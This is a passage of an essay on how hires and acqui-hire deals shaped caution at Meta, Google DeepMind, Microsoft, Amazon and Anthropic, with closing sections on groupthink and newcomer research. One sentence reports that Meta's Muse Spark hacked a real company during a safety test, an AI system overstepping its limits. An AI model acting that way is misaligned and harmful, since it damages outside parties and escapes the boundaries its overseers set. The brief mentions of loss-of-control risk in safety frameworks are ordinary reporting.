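Some of the newcomers were unhappy too. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reports that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight went back to OpenAI after less than a month. A Meta spokesperson said only Knight had belonged to the core lab. Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT, also reportedly signed papers to return to OpenAI, and four people told the Financial Times that Meta responded by naming him chief scientist. Meta said Zhao had been a co-founder and leader of the new lab from the start. Both accounts could be true if Meta formalized a role Zhao already held in order to keep him.

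One reported quarrel did concern speed. The Financial Times wrote that Zuckerberg was pressing Wang to move faster toward superintelligence. Meta called this "manufactured tension without basis in fact". Even if the report was right, Wang may have wanted more time to build a better model rather than to test one.

Meta was losing researchers before it created the new lab, so the lab can't have caused those departures. Fortune (2025) reported in June that researchers had been leaving for a year, among them Boris Cherny, who went to Anthropic and created its coding tool, Claude Code.

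### Why LeCun left

LeCun reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, until the new structure put him under Wang. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) relayed the news in November 2025 that LeCun planned to leave and start a company. In his Financial Times interview, LeCun called Wang inexperienced and said Wang did not know how research works or what would attract or repel a researcher.

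LeCun had reasons beyond what sounds like wounded pride. He thinks large language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, while Meta's recruits were, in his words, "completely LLM-pilled". Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) treats this disagreement as central to the quarrel. At a conference described in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he also complained that the new lab had pulled FAIR into its short-term goals and that there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. He insisted that he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg.

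None of these complaints was that Meta had become reckless. At the same conference, LeCun said that people who want to block AI because they think it is dangerous are like those who resisted the printing press. He had also argued hard for releasing Llama 2 in weekly debates among Meta's leaders, which ended when Zuckerberg agreed with him. When he left, Meta lost its best-known skeptic about catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), he then recruited his startup's founding team almost entirely from Meta's research organization. If those people shared his views, the researchers who stayed at Meta were more worried about AI, on average, than the whole group had been before.

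### Toner's forecast

In July 2025 Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman, predicted that Meta would struggle to hold its new group together. She said this in an interview, which VCPost's *Meta's AI Hiring Spree Could Backfire, Warns Former OpenAI Board Member* reports second-hand. Toner expected rivals to start poaching the recruits back on day one. She also said Zuckerberg would have to stand up to powerful people inside Meta who didn't want to lose, and wondered whether his personal involvement would be enough.

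The first prediction came true within weeks, but people also kept moving in the other direction. Meta hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, and The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* reports another hire in August 2026.

On the second point, Zuckerberg was quite willing to let powerful people lose. LeCun left, and in October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and its AI infrastructure teams. A year later the lab released Muse Wonder, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* as competitive with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Toner was right to expect internal conflict, but it did not stop Meta from catching up. She was also talking about Meta's ability to keep talented people, which has little to do with whether they would be careful.

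By October 2026, more than 200 researchers reported directly to Wang, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). Nobody can closely supervise that many people, so the habits they brought from OpenAI or Google may matter more at Meta than they would in a lab with several layers of managers.

### From open models to mostly closed ones

Meta's policy changed most clearly on open release, which means letting anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The newcomers were involved from the start. OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* relays a July 2025 New York Times report that Wang and a few other leaders of the lab had discussed dropping Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, and building a closed one. Meta said its position on open source was "unchanged", according to BusinessGhana's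 *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*.

Meta did change its position. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, and kept it closed. Axios' *Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026) reported that Wang had indicated some of the largest new models would stay closed. Meta's case is better evidence of newcomers' influence than most of what is known about OpenAI's recruits from Meta, because sources say a particular recruit took part in the discussion before the policy changed.

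Still, Zuckerberg had to approve it, and he had his own reasons. Behemoth had done badly in internal tests. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* described a plan for a closed model that customers would pay for. Zuckerberg had also said on a podcast in April 2024, more than a year before Wang arrived, that Meta might not release a model openly if its abilities made doing so irresponsible. In his July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", he again wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. Wang told an interviewer that he and Nat Friedman, another recruit, had helped write the letter, so the newcomers may have strengthened a reservation Zuckerberg already had.

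It is hard to say whether closing the models made Meta more cautious. A company can withdraw a closed model or monitor it for misuse, but outside researchers can't examine it as thoroughly. Axios thought Meta was closing its largest models where it saw a competitive advantage, so the extra control may be a side effect of a commercial decision.

The change was also incomplete. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that runs on a personal computer, with an essay by Zuckerberg. Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) says the essay warned against letting a few companies or governments control superintelligence. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported plans for more open models. But in September Meta would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin's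 *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### Meta's safety rules

On paper, Meta's safety rules became stricter after the newcomers arrived. Meta already had a framework for catastrophic risks, written to meet commitments it signed in May 2024. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a longer version on the day Muse Spark came out. The new version adds the risk of losing control of an AI system to the older concerns about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and promises a public safety report for each major release.

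Meta's announcement credits no individual with these changes, but some of the people who carried them out came from Scale. The author list of the Muse Spark safety report, which PulseAugur reproduces, includes Felix Binder and Alexander Fabbri, both formerly of Scale. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* says Meta tested the model with PropensityBench, which researchers at the university and Scale had developed. Carryover seems to have made Meta more careful here, or at least better at testing, though Meta could have used the same test without hiring anyone from Scale. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta also hired three founders and other staff of the startup Virtue AI to improve the security of its AI agents.

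Meta's new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives Wang, the chief AI officer, a lot of power. He and the director of alignment and risk, who works under him, decide how dangerous a model is before safeguards are applied, and a release needs his approval. Employees' reports of rule-breaking go to both of them and to an internal governance team. Wang therefore has to judge the models that his own lab is under pressure to release. Meta's board oversees compliance, but much less directly.

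The safety reports offer some evidence that the process affects releases. Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk before safeguards and released it in July after concluding that the safeguards had lowered the risk to moderate or less. But in August Muse Spark hacked a real company during a safety test, which suggests Meta had not isolated the test well enough.

By late 2026 Wang sounded more worried than Zuckerberg did. In October Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown among AI companies. In November Wang wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). When criticized, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model's launch for months, and cited Zuckerberg's call to spend most computing power on serving customers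 instead of on self-improving AI.

The delay is weaker evidence of caution than it sounds. Wang says the team that built Meta's Muse assistant had a prototype within two weeks and spent the next seven months fixing unstable behavior and a poor user experience. Some of that work probably made the product safer, but any company would want to do it before launching to millions of people.

### What DeepMind wanted from Google

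DeepMind's founders sought safeguards on their technology before they sold the company. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, it promised them that nobody would use the technology for military purposes and agreed to set up an ethics board. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that a separate agreement gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind built.

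This would have been an extraordinary concession, since Google would have paid for a technology and then handed it to someone else. It would also have been easy to make in 2014, when AGI seemed very distant. Google never published the board's membership. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the deal created a safety council that included Musk and met only once, at SpaceX. Musk came away thinking it was useless. That was one reason he soon helped to found OpenAI, which became Google's strongest competitor.

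The founders then sought more independence. According to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, they spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in spring 2021. DeepMind publicly praised its partnership with Google and Google's support.

The dispute was about both risk and control. If someone believes that whoever owns AGI could do enormous harm, then asking for control is a safety measure. Getting control would also have suited the people asking very well, since they would have kept Google's money while answering to it less. DeepMind needed that money, having lost £477 million in 2019, the year its parent company forgave £1.1 billion of its debt. A team that depends so heavily on its owner has little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

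DeepMind was not always the more careful group, either. Its leaders had thought hard about a machine that might be decades away, but much less about the patient records they already had. In 2017 Britain's data regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test a medical app. The ruling was against the trust, but DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data.

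### Merging DeepMind with Google Brain

Google also had an AI lab in California called Google Brain, founded in 2011. Brain's researchers had a lot of freedom to choose their own projects, while DeepMind's leaders organized large teams around ambitious goals. The labs competed for computing power and sometimes duplicated each other's work. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared and nine years after Google bought DeepMind, Google merged them into Google DeepMind. Brain's Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, took charge of the merged lab, which did most of Google's AI research.

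Publication soon became contentious. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and one researcher could not imagine the company doing so now. The company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that its new policies preserved researchers' ability to contribute to the field.

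The restrictions on publishing began before Brain merged with DeepMind, so DeepMind's more controlled culture doesn't explain how they started. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, two months before the merger, Dean told Brain's staff that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. In January, Hassabis had independently told *Time* that DeepMind might have to publish less, partly because some of those who read its research contributed nothing in return. Both leaders were responding to competition. Secrecy can also keep dangerous methods from spreading, so safety and commercial motives are hard to separate, but a delay that applies to "strategic" papers looks mainly commercial.

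The labs also can't be sorted into one that was cautious about release and one that wasn't. DeepMind kept its chatbot Sparrow private. Google had also held back a chatbot built at Brain, which frustrated some of its creators, including Noam Shazeer. After ChatGPT came out, Google released Bard in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar" and that a manager had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. Google responded that responsible AI remained a top priority. All of this happened before the merger, so DeepMind taking over the top of Google's research can't have been why Google rushed the release.

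DeepMind gave Google a more formal approach to extreme risks. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out dangerous abilities to look for in models such as Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published similar rules, so Google might have done the same without DeepMind's influence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and 60 British lawmakers later accused it of breaking an international commitment. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

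The 2014 promise on military use held up less well. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools, abandoning the standard DeepMind had once demanded of it. Hassabis had made that demand himself, but he co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and work with companies to support national security. He may have sincerely changed his mind as the world changed.

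Google DeepMind has since lost prominent people from both of the old labs, including Shazeer and John Jumper. The Next Web reports that DeepMind has enforced contracts that make departing staff wait six to twelve months, on full salary, before joining a competitor. By the time some of them start their new jobs, they may know more about Google's working habits than about its latest models.

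## What happened to startup teams after license-and-hire deals

Google bought all of DeepMind, including its contracts and losses. Since 2024, large technology firms have often taken only the parts of a startup they wanted. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired teams from Adept and Covariant, and Google hired teams from Character.AI and Windsurf. Each time, the larger firm also paid to license the startup's technology. Meta's deal with Scale AI was similar, except that Meta also bought shares in the company.

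### How the deals work

The license in these deals covers the startup's models, software or data. It is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can in theory keep selling the same technology to other customers. The employees who move get pay and stock from the buyer. The buyer pays the license fee to the startup, which can pass it on to its investors and remaining employees.

Investors may do only a little better than break even. In an article about Adept, Sherwood News compares a return of 1.5 times investors' money with the ten times or more that venture capitalists want from a successful startup. Founders may accept such a deal because carrying on alone looks worse. According to the technology site GeekWire, Adept said that its original plan would have required a lot of attention to fundraising.

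Buyers like these deals partly because they are fast. As Siegler argues in *About Those "Hackquisitions"*, regulators can hold up a purchase for months, while a company can hire a team and sign a license almost at once. The buyer can also leave behind products, employees and legal problems that would have come with a purchase.

Employees who are not hired can do badly. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a coding tool, but the purchase fell through. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Siegler writes that the others apparently got no compensation, which caused a backlash. He adds that another startup, Cognition, then bought what was left of the company.

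In a license-and-hire deal, unlike in a purchase, the buyer chooses which people to take, and this could affect which norms they bring. A company that wants better models will mostly choose people who build them and leave behind those who answer complaints or remove harmful content. The team that arrives may therefore know much less about how the startup's technology has gone wrong than about what it can do.

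### When hiring a team counts as a merger

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. For a merger, British law requires two "enterprises" to stop being distinct, and Microsoft had not bought Inflection. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* explains that an enterprise is a set of business activities and need not be a separate legal entity. AI models soon become obsolete without further work, so the people who develop them are the core of the business. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team and could use its technology. The CMA concluded that this was a merger it could review, and added that hiring a team with the right know-how might count even if the buyer acquired nothing else.

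The deal also had to meet a size test. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. With ChatGPT included, Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25 percent of British visits to chatbot websites, of which Inflection contributed at most five percentage points. The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and put little pressure on its rivals.

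American law is less settled. Since 1976, companies have had to notify the government before large mergers, and regulators now review most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026). The law covers purchases of shares or assets, and buyers generally believe that hiring people and signing a non-exclusive license is neither, so they file nothing. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) suggests that companies consider documenting a decision not to report, in case regulators later treat the deal as a purchase of assets.

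The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has become more hostile to license-and-hire deals but has not yet changed its rules. In March 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public whether the filing rules adequately cover these deals. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes deals that leave a startup intact but unable to compete. The next day, the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting rules (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal had already urged both agencies to stop companies from avoiding the usual reviews.

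In June the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency was getting better at finding out about the deals early, and was still studying whether its powers were sufficient. It can challenge unreported deals, but Ferguson acknowledged that completed ones are hard to undo. The FTC hopes to propose new filing rules by the end of 2026. The public would then typically have at least 60 days to comment (DLA Piper, 2026), so the present rules will probably last well into 2027.

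All these reviews concern competition. A regulator may object that a deal removes a rival, but it has little reason to ask who will look after the startup's users or whether the new team will make the buyer less careful.

### Where the five teams ended up

The share of staff who moved ranged from almost everyone at Inflection to a small minority at Windsurf. News reports do not cover everyone up to late 2026, so the last column gives the latest confirmed position.

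| Deal | Date | Reported sum | Staff who moved | Leader's post after the deal | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft | March 2024 | about $650 million | almost all | Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | Suleyman still there in June 2026, working on models |
| Adept and Amazon | June 2024 | about $330 million | about two-thirds | David Luan, head of a team building AI agents | one of five co-founders still there in February 2026 |
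| Character.AI and Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | just under a quarter | Noam Shazeer, co-leader of Gemini | Shazeer left in June 2026 |
| Covariant and Amazon | August 2024 | $380 million, plus $20 million a year later | about a quarter | Pieter Abbeel, in the robotics group | Abbeel runs research on Amazon's most advanced models |
| Windsurf and Google | July 2025 | about $2.4 billion | about a sixth | Varun Mohan, at Google DeepMind | Mohan still there in November 2025 |

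Some of these figures are uncertain. Microsoft's license fee comes from a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, but the sum for Adept comes from Siegler's commentary. The shares for Character.AI and Windsurf are based on press reports that about 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees and about 40 of Windsurf's roughly 250 went to Google. Amazon said around 20 people would stay at Adept, which had about 100, while Senator Wyden's office cited a report that close to 66 percent went to Amazon. Both can be right if about 14 people went somewhere else.

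Amazon gave Luan authority over most of the Adept recruits and an existing Amazon team working on automation, according to a memo by Rohit Prasad, then the head of Amazon's AGI group, that GeekWire published. In December 2024 Luan's group became a research lab in San Francisco. Its first major release was Nova Act, a model and set of tools for building agents that carry out tasks in a web browser.

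Most of the Adept founders who joined Amazon soon left. Erich Elsen left after four months, and Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye after about a year, according to GeekWire's review of LinkedIn profiles. Luan followed in February 2026. Kelsey Szot was then the only co-founder still there, although another Adept recruit, Bryan Silverthorn, still led research on training agents. Few of Adept's leaders therefore remained to defend whatever attitude to risk the team had brought to Amazon. The lab grew to about 80 people at its peak, but Amazon has since closed its San Francisco site during a round of layoffs, GeekWire also reported.

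Covariant's team joined the group that builds robots for Amazon's warehouses, according to GeekWire. In late 2025 Amazon put Abbeel, a Berkeley professor and Covariant's best-known founder, in charge of the research team that builds its most advanced models. He arrived to work on warehouse robots but now has more power over Amazon's frontier models than anyone who remains from Adept, although Siegler wrote in 2026 that the Covariant team seemed "pretty much gone". A career in robotics, where a mistake can injure someone nearby, might make a person more careful, but that is a guess. The public record contains no example of Abbeel delaying or hastening a release.

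Mohan and former Windsurf colleagues continued to work on coding tools at Google. They helped build Antigravity, a coding tool the company released in November 2025.

Suleyman, Luan, Shazeer and Abbeel all stayed for at least 18 months, which is respectable for startup leaders in large companies. They may have stayed largely because they would have lost stock and bonuses by leaving earlier. Eighteen months is long enough to change how a team works, but a leader who is waiting for a payment may not try.

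### Noam Shazeer's return to Google

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and, with seven others, wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* that Shazeer helped build LaMDA, the chatbot that Google held back, with Daniel De Freitas, another Google researcher, and left in 2021. Kahn adds that people think Shazeer wrote an anonymous memo, later leaked, that called Google too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to succeed against nimbler rivals.

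The two researchers founded Character.AI, whose users could talk to chatbots that played celebrities, fictional characters or invented friends. Goldman (2024) writes in *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign* that investors valued the company at $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In interviews that year, before Google hired him, Shazeer said large companies wouldn't launch anything fun because they saw too much risk to their brands. He also said a company could release an AI friend much faster than an AI doctor, because a friend is just entertainment and can make things up.

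Google brought both founders back in August 2024. On June 18, 2026, Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI in a post that Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) quotes. He called it a difficult decision but gave no reason. The announcement came more than 22 months after the deal, though Siegler puts it at less than a year.

Google had become much quicker to release AI before Noam Shazeer returned through its deal with Character.AI. It launched Bard 17 months before the deal, so it had already largely accepted his main criticism when it paid to get him back.

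Google hired too few people from Character.AI to change its staff's average attitude to caution, so any substantial effect would have to come from Shazeer's authority over Gemini.

The most suspicious episode during Shazeer's second stint at Google is the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. No public account says that he made that decision, and Sergey Brin, the company's more powerful co-founder, also wanted it to be bolder. Brin said in September 2024 that Google had been too timid about deploying language models. Early the next year, he complained in a memo to Gemini staff that it could not keep building "nanny products", The Verge reported. According to The Wall Street Journal, Brin had also helped to bring Shazeer back. Rehiring Shazeer may therefore have been more a result of Brin's impatience than a reason Google became less cautious.

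In June 2026, current and former employees still routinely described Google DeepMind to Kahn as bureaucratic and highly risk-averse, much as the leaked memo had, which suggests that Shazeer changed little. They did not necessarily mean that it was cautious about safety, because a lab can require many approvals for a launch and still test too little for dangerous abilities. Alphabet's defenders gave a business reason for the caution, saying that a company with billions of users and profits to protect can't take the chances that OpenAI and Anthropic take.

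The deal may have influenced other employees. Kahn writes that Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from it. A researcher whose project Google considers too risky to release could reasonably conclude that leaving pays better than waiting. If people who dislike Google's pace keep moving to OpenAI, Google will become slower and OpenAI faster, though Shazeer has not said that he left because of pace this time.

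### Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had a much longer public record on the dangers of AI. In 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, a book about how governments and companies might contain AI and synthetic biology. But he had also led DeepMind's health work, for which a London hospital trust unlawfully shared patient records. His past gives reasons to expect both caution and haste.

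In March 2024 Microsoft put Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, which ran consumer products such as the chatbot Copilot. The CMA examined internal documents from both companies and found that the deal let the Inflection team continue its earlier plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. Siegler adds that Microsoft made the consumer version of Copilot look like Inflection's chatbot, Pi, and thinks this hasn't worked. This is unusually good evidence of carryover, but only of a product plan and a style of chatbot.

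Suleyman has clearly influenced what Microsoft says about AI. In August 2025 he argued in an essay that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. In October, shortly after OpenAI announced plans to allow erotica for adults, he said Microsoft would not offer it. The next month he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits they set. In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system if it might run out of control.

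The refusal to offer erotica is the most convincing of these statements because a rival was preparing to sell it. But Microsoft had less to lose than OpenAI, since it earns most of its money from businesses. The promise to stop developing a dangerous system requires no sacrifice until someone has to decide that a particular system is dangerous.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI may also explain the talk of humanist superintelligence. Until October 2025, the contract restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. A new agreement lifted the restriction, and Suleyman announced the superintelligence team about a week later. Anyone running Microsoft AI would have had to explain the new ambition to the public, and the obvious choice was to be reassuring. Microsoft also had formal rules on responsible AI long before Suleyman arrived, and it had set up an office for the subject in 2019.

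Microsoft has since given Copilot to another executive and moved Suleyman to its foundation models, the general-purpose models it builds products on. He now has less say over how a consumer chatbot treats lonely users, but possibly more over how capable and independent Microsoft's own models become. The change will also show whether his influence on Copilot lasts. The ban on erotica has probably become a norm at Microsoft if his successor keeps it even when it hurts business, but if it disappears, it depended on who was in charge.

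### What stayed behind at Character.AI

Character.AI kept its app and its millions of users, many of them teenagers. Roughly 100 employees stayed, but the company lost both founders and many of the researchers who had trained its models. It said it would make more use of other companies' models.

Character.AI already had safety problems at the time of the deal. Goldman writes that critics had objected to its chatbots based on Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein. After the company tightened its filters, the critics questioned whether teenagers should be making friends with chatbots or using them as therapists.

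In October 2024, less than three months after the deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide that February. She said he had become dependent on one of Character.AI's chatbots. Google replied that it was a separate company and had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including claims against Google. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

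A license-and-hire deal doesn't easily free a company from the startup's liabilities. Google had not bought Character.AI, but it still had to defend itself over a death that occurred before the deal. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether Google was responsible, and future buyers still don't know how far this kind of deal protects them.

Employees who stayed and new recruits took on the work of making Character.AI's app safer. In October 2024 the company said it had recently hired a head of trust and safety, and announced new protections for minors. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a far stricter limit than it had imposed under its founders. Its chief executive by then was Karandeep Anand, a former Meta executive, which makes this another exception to the stereotype of careless recruits from Meta. Lawsuits and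 the threat of new laws probably influenced the decision more than Anand's background did.

Meanwhile, the founders and researchers were working on Gemini. They could have taught Google a lot about how people become attached to chatbots, but they had left Character.AI before the first of these suits and before most of the changes that followed, so the people who learned the most from the company's failures were probably people Google had not hired.

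The Covariant deal raises a different worry, that a startup may become too weak to serve its customers. The encyclopedia article *Covariant (company)* attributes the price in the table to a whistleblower's 2025 complaint to three federal agencies. *Whistleblower alleges Amazon's AI licensing deal violated antitrust laws*, which relays a Washington Post report, says the complaint also describes limits on Covariant's ability to sell its technology that would make it a "zombie" company. The FTC confirmed that it was reviewing the complaint, but the allegations remain unproven. If they are true, warehouses that use Covariant's robots depend on a company with little future for repairs and safety fixes.

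### Small purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have also absorbed small startups, often by buying them outright. When OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was buying Statsig, it said the startup would keep operating independently from its Seattle office and that any further integration would be gradual. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, took a senior post at OpenAI from which he could influence thousands of people, while most of his team could keep its own habits without affecting anyone else's.

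Anthropic made its first acquisition, Bun, in December 2025. Bun makes open-source software for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already relied on it. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, said the same team would keep developing the software in public under the same license. The team could affect Claude Code's reliability, but it had only about 14 people and no obvious role in deciding when to release a model, so it is unlikely to have changed Anthropic's attitude to caution.

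Anthropic hired the three founders of Humanloop and about a dozen of its engineers and researchers, without buying the startup's assets. Humanloop made tools that helped other companies test and monitor their AI products, so its staff had looked for failures before customers found them. These recruits may well have made Anthropic more cautious, though they were too few to have much effect outside their own teams. Humanloop shut down its service, and its customers had to find another way to check their models.

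## Whether outsiders correct the blind spots of a safety-focused lab

The testers whom Anthropic hired from Humanloop already cared about finding failures in AI products. Recruits who care about other things might be useful too, if they notice mistakes that a lab's founders and the founders' friends all make. The argument for hiring such people has four premises:

1. A lab that recruits mainly from one community fills up with people who make the same mistakes.
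2. Outsiders know or believe different things.
3. Outsiders say so at work.
4. The lab acts on what they say.

No one has tested this whole chain inside an AI lab, but there is some evidence on each link.

### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose n people each estimate how dangerous a model is. Each person's estimate is typically off by 1 unit, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average is then

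√(r + (1 − r) / n)

If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and a hundred people together do ten times better than one. If r is 0.5, the hundred do slightly worse than two people whose errors are unrelated, and hiring thousands more from the same community hardly helps. The table uses these invented numbers, then adds five outsiders whose errors are unrelated to the insiders'.

| Whose estimates the lab averages | Typical error |
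|---|---|
| 100 people with unrelated errors | 0.10 |
| 100 people from one community (r = 0.5) | 0.71 |
| The same 100 and five independent outsiders, each person counting equally | 0.68 |
| The same 105 people, with the outsiders' average counting for half | 0.42 |
| As above, but the outsiders come from one firm and share errors too (r = 0.5) | 0.53 |

Five outsiders can therefore help a great deal, but only if the lab gives each of them far more weight than an insider. They also help more if they don't all come from the same place.

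Nobody has measured r at Anthropic. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, so r was probably well above zero. But that community has a term, "p(doom)", for a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which suggests that its members' estimates differ.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis made groupthink famous in a 1972 book about disastrous decisions in American foreign policy. He defined it as the way people in a close-knit group think when their wish to agree overrides their motivation to assess the alternatives realistically. A central case was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, one of President Kennedy's advisers, opposed the plan in writing but said little against it in the decisive meetings, and later regretted it.

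Janis thought cohesion was most dangerous when combined with other conditions, such as isolation from outside experts, a leader who pushes a favorite option, or members who share the same background and ideology. Typical symptoms of groupthink include an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality and a crude view of its rivals. This sounds a lot like an AI lab whose founders left an employer they distrusted, but also like many successful startups.

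Janis chose cases knowing how they had ended, so others had to test his theory of groupthink. In a 1977 laboratory experiment by Matie Flowers, teams proposed more solutions and used more facts when their leader encouraged discussion. Team cohesion made no clear difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) rated historical accounts of government decisions and similarly found that poor procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion did not.

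The tests support Janis's claims about leadership and procedure better than his claims about closeness. A lab that hires hundreds of strangers may keep its blind spots unless its leaders ask for objections before giving their own view, which can help even a lab full of friends make good decisions.

### Experiments with newcomers

Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested the effect of a newcomer on a group in *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009). Three members of the same university fraternity or sorority began discussing a murder case, and a fourth person joined them about five minutes later (Kellogg School of Management, 2009). The newcomer came from either their own house or another one. The researchers also varied how many of the original three agreed with the newcomer about who was guilty.

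Groups joined by a stranger named the right suspect 60 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for groups joined by someone from their own house. Yet the groups with strangers were less confident in their answers and thought they had worked together less well. An AI lab could easily underrate newcomers' contributions if it judged them by how comfortable its meetings felt.

The strangers helped by changing how the original members behaved, particularly those who agreed with an outsider against their own friends, rather than by bringing new ideas. That awkward position seems to have made people think harder about their reasons, and Liljenquist told BYU News that the discomfort led to a better process. In groups where the newcomer came from the same house, however, people who sided with the newcomer felt validated but did worse than those who did not, according to *The Pain is Worth the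 Gain*, an earlier abstract of the research.

This is partly good news for labs, because an outsider may help without having any special knowledge. But the groups met only briefly, and the benefit may fade once people have shared an office for a year and know each other well. The murder case also had a right answer, while the people deciding on a launch may never learn whether they were right.

In the field experiment reported in *How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?*, teams that received a new employee reflected more on their work and goals than teams that received none. The effect was similar whether or not the newcomer shared the dominant educational background. However, existing staff rated newcomers with a different education as less competent and less cooperative, even though these newcomers performed just as well. A biologist who joins a team of software engineers might be underrated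 in the same way.

Outsiders also have to speak up to correct a lab's blind spots. Phillips and Loyd point out that researchers have often treated visible differences between people as a stand-in for differences in what they know and think, though either can exist without the other. In their experiments, people with a dissenting view voiced it more persistently and confidently when the group was visibly mixed, probably because everyone already expected some disagreement. A new hire who looks and talks like everyone else at the lab may therefore find it harder to object than one who obviously comes from somewhere else.

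Instead of bringing in outsiders who disagree, some organizations assign one person to argue the other side. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such a devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed. Real dissent led people to think of more solutions, and more original ones. A devil's advocate could even lead people to think of further reasons for what they already believed. People can presumably tell that someone playing a role will drop the objection when the meeting ends. For a lab, this means an assigned "red team" in a strategy discussion is a poor substitute for hiring a few people who think the strategy is wrong.

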